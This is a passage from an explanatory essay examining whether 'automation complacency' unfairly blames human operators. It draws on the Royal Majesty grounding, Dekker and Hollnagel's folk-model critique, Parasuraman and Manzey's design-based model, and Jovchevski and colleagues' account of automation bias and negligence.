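Moray and Inagaki also complained that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie in poor design. This is separate from their complaint about measurement. Even if researchers agreed how often a person should look at a gauge, and showed that someone had looked less often, the fault might still lie with whoever designed the display or gave that person too much else to do.

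Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant who reviewed the idea for a 2012 conference, noted that people often use "complacency" to suggest wilful and ill-advised neglect. Readers of an accident report will probably take the word as that accusation, even though a psychologist may mean only that the operator looked infrequently.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

In June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with about 1,500 people on board, ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought they were. Nobody was hurt. Soon after the ship left Bermuda, a frayed cable had cut off the GPS receiver from its antenna. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 30 hours.

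The US National Transportation Safety Board included the watch officers' overreliance on the automated bridge system in its statement of probable cause. The officers plotted the ship's position every hour, but they took it from the GPS receiver and did not check it against the separate radio navigation set on the bridge. They also explained away several signs that the ship was off course. The second officer failed to find a buoy that marked the route but told the captain he had seen it.

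The design of the equipment is another explanation. When the GPS receiver lost its signal, it switched to dead reckoning, sounded an alarm for about a second, and showed the change of mode in small letters on its display. The autopilot did not recognise the change. Its position-error alarm went off if the GPS position differed too much from its own dead-reckoning estimate. But both positions now came from dead reckoning, so they agreed and the alarm stayed silent.

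The officers checked the position regularly, but on an instrument that was itself wrong, and plotting from it more often would have given them the same false position. That makes it hard to describe their mistake as looking too seldom. They needed to look at another source. Someone who calls them complacent has to mean that they failed to cross-check, and it is fair to ask why the equipment was not designed to do that for them.

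The investigators' statement of probable cause also names the cruise line's failure to train its officers adequately and deficiencies in the design of the bridge system. So an investigator can find that people relied too much on a machine without putting all the blame on them. Moray and Inagaki's complaint is stronger against accounts that blame only the officers.

There is also experimental evidence that design can change how often people make this kind of mistake. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a 1992 study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which pilots dealt with a simulated engine fire. An automated checklist advised them to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% did so. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error. This difference suggests that the pilots' character is at best a partial explanation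 for the error.

### The charge that complacency is a folk model

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, two safety researchers, took the criticism further. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used automation-induced complacency as their main example of a "folk model", a common-sense idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They made three charges against such models:

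- They substitute one label for another, when a scientific account would break a large idea down into parts that researchers can measure.
- They are immune to falsification, so no observation could count against them.
- People easily overgeneralise them to situations they were never meant to cover.

These points help explain how blame can replace explanation, though none of them is a charge of unfairness. If "the crew were complacent" means little more than "the crew missed the signs", it adds an accusation but no explanation of why they missed them.

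The charge about labels has decent support. According to Innes-Jones, writers have defined complacency in terms of boredom, overconfidence, contentment, overreliance, trust and attention, among other things, and scientists hardly agree on what it is or how it develops. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which accident investigators use to sort causes, lists complacency as an adverse mental state but doesn't define it.

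The charge that complacency can't be falsified is fair to some accident reports. An investigator who infers complacency from a missed warning, and then uses complacency to explain why the crew missed it, can't be proved wrong. The charge is less fair to the experiments, because Thackray and Touchstone's prediction that reliance would grow failed, and the prediction by Parasuraman's group that competing work would matter could have failed too. However, Bagheri and Jamieson declined to call people complacent even if they monitored less than the calculated optimum, which suggests that researchers don't always agree on what counts as evidence of complacency.

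The term is often overgeneralised outside aviation too. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005 and classified 75% of them under "complacency and over familiarity". In a 2015 near miss outside Doncaster, a team walked back along a line without having the trains stopped, because they had done the same safely earlier that day. They agreed afterwards that they had been complacent. Perhaps they were, but they were not supervising a machine, so experiments with automated gauges do little to explain their behaviour.

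Dekker and Hollnagel proposed that human factors researchers pay less attention to uncertain, inferred states of mind and more to characteristics of performance. Moray's definition largely meets this proposal because an eye tracker can record a sampling rate, so it is less open to their criticism than Wiener's "low index of suspicion". But a researcher who has measured how often an operator looked can simply report the number. Calling the operator "complacent" adds blame, and it is not obvious what else it adds.

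### The reply from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

Dekker had also criticised the wider approach to automation from which this research came. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, he and Woods (2002) argued against dividing work between people and machines by listing what each is better at. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) Dividing work this way makes sense only if a machine can take over part of a job without changing the rest, but in practice automation changes the job and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. On the Royal Majesty, GPS saved the officers some navigation, but it also meant they had to supervise the system, which created new ways to fail.

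Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered both papers in 2008. The word "abracadabra" in one paper's title was a criticism of a framework for designing automation that the three had published in 2000. They called this a caricature and listed errors in the paper's description of the framework. They also defended situation awareness (knowing what is going on around you), mental workload and trust in automation as scientifically sound ideas. They cited a large body of experiments and argued that researchers can measure all three through people's behaviour, physiological signs and their own reports, with computer models as a further aid.

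Someone can have high trust in automation and still monitor it well, so a claim about trust is not just another way of describing performance. This is a good answer to the charge that ideas such as trust are only labels. Defenders of these ideas also rejected the charge that nobody could falsify them.

But they were not defending complacency, and their defence does not easily extend to it. They stressed that their three constructs are distinct from performance, whereas poor performance was the evidence for complacency in the 1993 experiments. Trust is the closest of the three to complacency, but the Toronto experiment did not link it to poor monitoring. A large number of experiments also does not rebut the charge of overgeneralisation, because a well-supported idea can still be applied where it doesn't belong. The complaint about blame remains too, since Moray and Inagaki could accept that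 trust is measurable and still object to accusing people of having too much of it.

### Complacency as a cost of design

Parasuraman and Manzey came closer to answering the blame complaint in 2010, with a model that covers both complacency and automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. In the model, three kinds of influence combine to make a person more or less likely to neglect the automation:

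- The person: their attitude to technology, personality and experience.
- The task: how much other work competes for attention, and who is accountable for the result.
- The system: how reliable and consistent it is, and how much of the job it does.

This tendency affects where people direct their attention. Neglecting the automation usually has no visible consequence, because the automation usually works. Each uneventful period strengthens the tendency, because the person learns that skipping a check does no harm. A failure weakens it, at least if the person notices.

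On this account, an employer who installs very reliable equipment is in effect teaching people not to check it. Parasuraman and Manzey therefore described complacency and automation bias as drawbacks of certain automation designs, and not just another kind of human error. They also concluded that complacency affects experts too and that simple practice does not overcome it, so it would be odd to treat something so widespread as a personal failing.

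Designers can work on the system's part in this. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, Parasuraman and Manzey found more bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only helps to analyse the situation, and more when it does not show users a confidence level each time. Operators normally have no say in either of these design choices.

Still, explaining why people do something does not always excuse it. Drivers who speed for years without an accident also learn that speeding does no harm, and most people would still blame them if they hit someone. The difference, if there is one, is probably that drivers know the speed limit, while someone told to supervise an automated system often does not know how much supervision is enough.

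Parasuraman and Manzey's vocabulary also fits poorly with their conclusion. They define complacency and automation bias as responses "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system", and they keep the word "misuse" for relying on automation too much. "Overtrust" means more trust than the system deserves, which is already a judgment, and "misuse" is something a user does. "Misuse" comes from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who had a matching term, "abuse", for designers and managers automating a job without regard for the people left to do the rest. A critic might reasonably ask why the operator's share of the problem got its own research literature under a name like "complacency".

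### Replacing the word

Innes-Jones suggested dropping the term "complacency" and talking about how people perceive and tolerate risk. One person may check less because they do not realise the automation could fail. Another may know the risk and decide it is small enough to accept. "Complacency" covers both, although the first person needs information and the second may be right or may need a reason to change their mind.

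The proposal fits quite well with the earlier calculation Innes-Jones described, in which an operator weighs the lower workload from monitoring less against the risk of missing a failure. If the operator perceives that risk accurately and weighs it sensibly, the result is Moray's eutactic monitoring. Under the proposal, an operator can therefore monitor rarely without being at fault.

It does not necessarily move the blame, though. The rail investigators considered Innes-Jones's approach in their study of track workers, and judged that better risk perception by site controllers or signallers might have prevented five of the ten recent near misses they examined. They also recommended that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, review how it develops leadership and risk perception in staff who lead work on the line. This may be good advice, but it still relies mainly on changing the workers.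 Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy that welcomed the proposal, also thought "complacency" a convenient but judgemental label.

In their later work, *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) are less interested in finding a better word for the operator's shortcomings than in challenging the habit of treating people as a liability. They do not mention complacency by name. They start from an irony that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983: companies introduce automation because it can do a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it does so properly. Their main modern example is the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes after software that the pilots had not been told about pushed the nose down. Some people still blamed the pilots. Hollnagel and Dekker would rather investigators asked workers why it makes sense to them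 to work as they do.

Moray and Dekker both object to blaming operators, but their positions differ. Moray wanted a proper calculation of how people should monitor before anyone accused them of complacency. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, favours studying how people make sense of a situation together over using normative models of individual thinking and "focusing on suboptimal human performance". An exact optimum for monitoring would satisfy Moray's demand, but it would also give investigators a more precise way to find operators deficient, which Dekker presumably does not want.

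### Does negligence need a standard?

Jovchevski and colleagues, who write about AI systems as well as older automated aids, are more willing to blame. They distinguish between two kinds of automation bias. In the "weak" kind, a person follows an aid, or takes its silence as reassurance, without consulting evidence that would have contradicted it. In the "strong" kind, the person has attended to that evidence and follows the aid anyway. They think weak automation bias closely resembles complacency and, where the stakes are high, can amount to negligence: a culpable failure to take the care that the situation reasonably demands. (They cite a 2023 paper by Coco as having already examined negligence in connection with complacency.)

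Jovchevski and colleagues limit which errors count as automation bias. An error counts only if the operator could in practice have consulted the contradicting evidence, and poor design or heavy workload can make that unreasonably hard. Errors that people make because of an unreasonable workload are therefore excluded. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts spent only a few seconds on each target proposed by an AI system called Lavender. They argue that if the analysts had no time to verify the targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system rather than automation bias, in which case others may still be to blame.

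This resolves much of Moray and Inagaki's worry about design, but it raises their question about standards again. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible if someone with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction "with optimal cognitive effort". If optimal means as much effort as possible, the standard is complete verification, as in the Berlin experiments, and almost anyone with other work to do will fall short. If it means the best amount of effort given that other work, somebody has to work out that amount.

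In a 2017 experiment by David Lyell and colleagues, 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system and made more errors when it gave wrong advice than when it gave none. Jovchevski and colleagues classify this as weak automation bias, partly because students with the aid looked up less of the information they could have used to check it. But people can look up less with an aid than without one and still look up enough. Saving them some of that work is usually one reason for providing the aid.

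Jovchevski and colleagues' treatment of strong automation bias has a similar problem. In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with AI assistance, and in 67 cases they dropped their own assessment for the AI's. This made the estimate better 29 times and worse 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias, but the experts could not have known in advance which cases would turn out badly. Judging the decision to defer by its result is close to inferring poor monitoring from missed failures, which Moray and Inagaki objected to.

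Negligence has a familiar standard that resembles Moray's. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. The earlier gauge calculation has the same form. The precaution is a glance, the probability is the chance that a failure is visible at that moment, and the loss is the harm from missing it. Judging an operator negligent by this rule therefore requires values for the harm of a miss and the burden of a glance, which the 1993 experiment lacked.

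Judging whether an operator checked often enough may not require precise numbers, however. The legal standard is reasonable care, which leaves some room below the optimum, and a rough estimate is enough when the effort of checking and the risk of not checking are far apart. On the Royal Majesty, comparing the GPS position with the other navigation set once an hour would have taken the officers little effort, and an error could have endangered 1,500 people. It is reasonable to say they should have done it, without calculating an ideal sampling rate. The same reasoning counts against the equipment's designers, who could have made the alarm last until someone acknowledged it.
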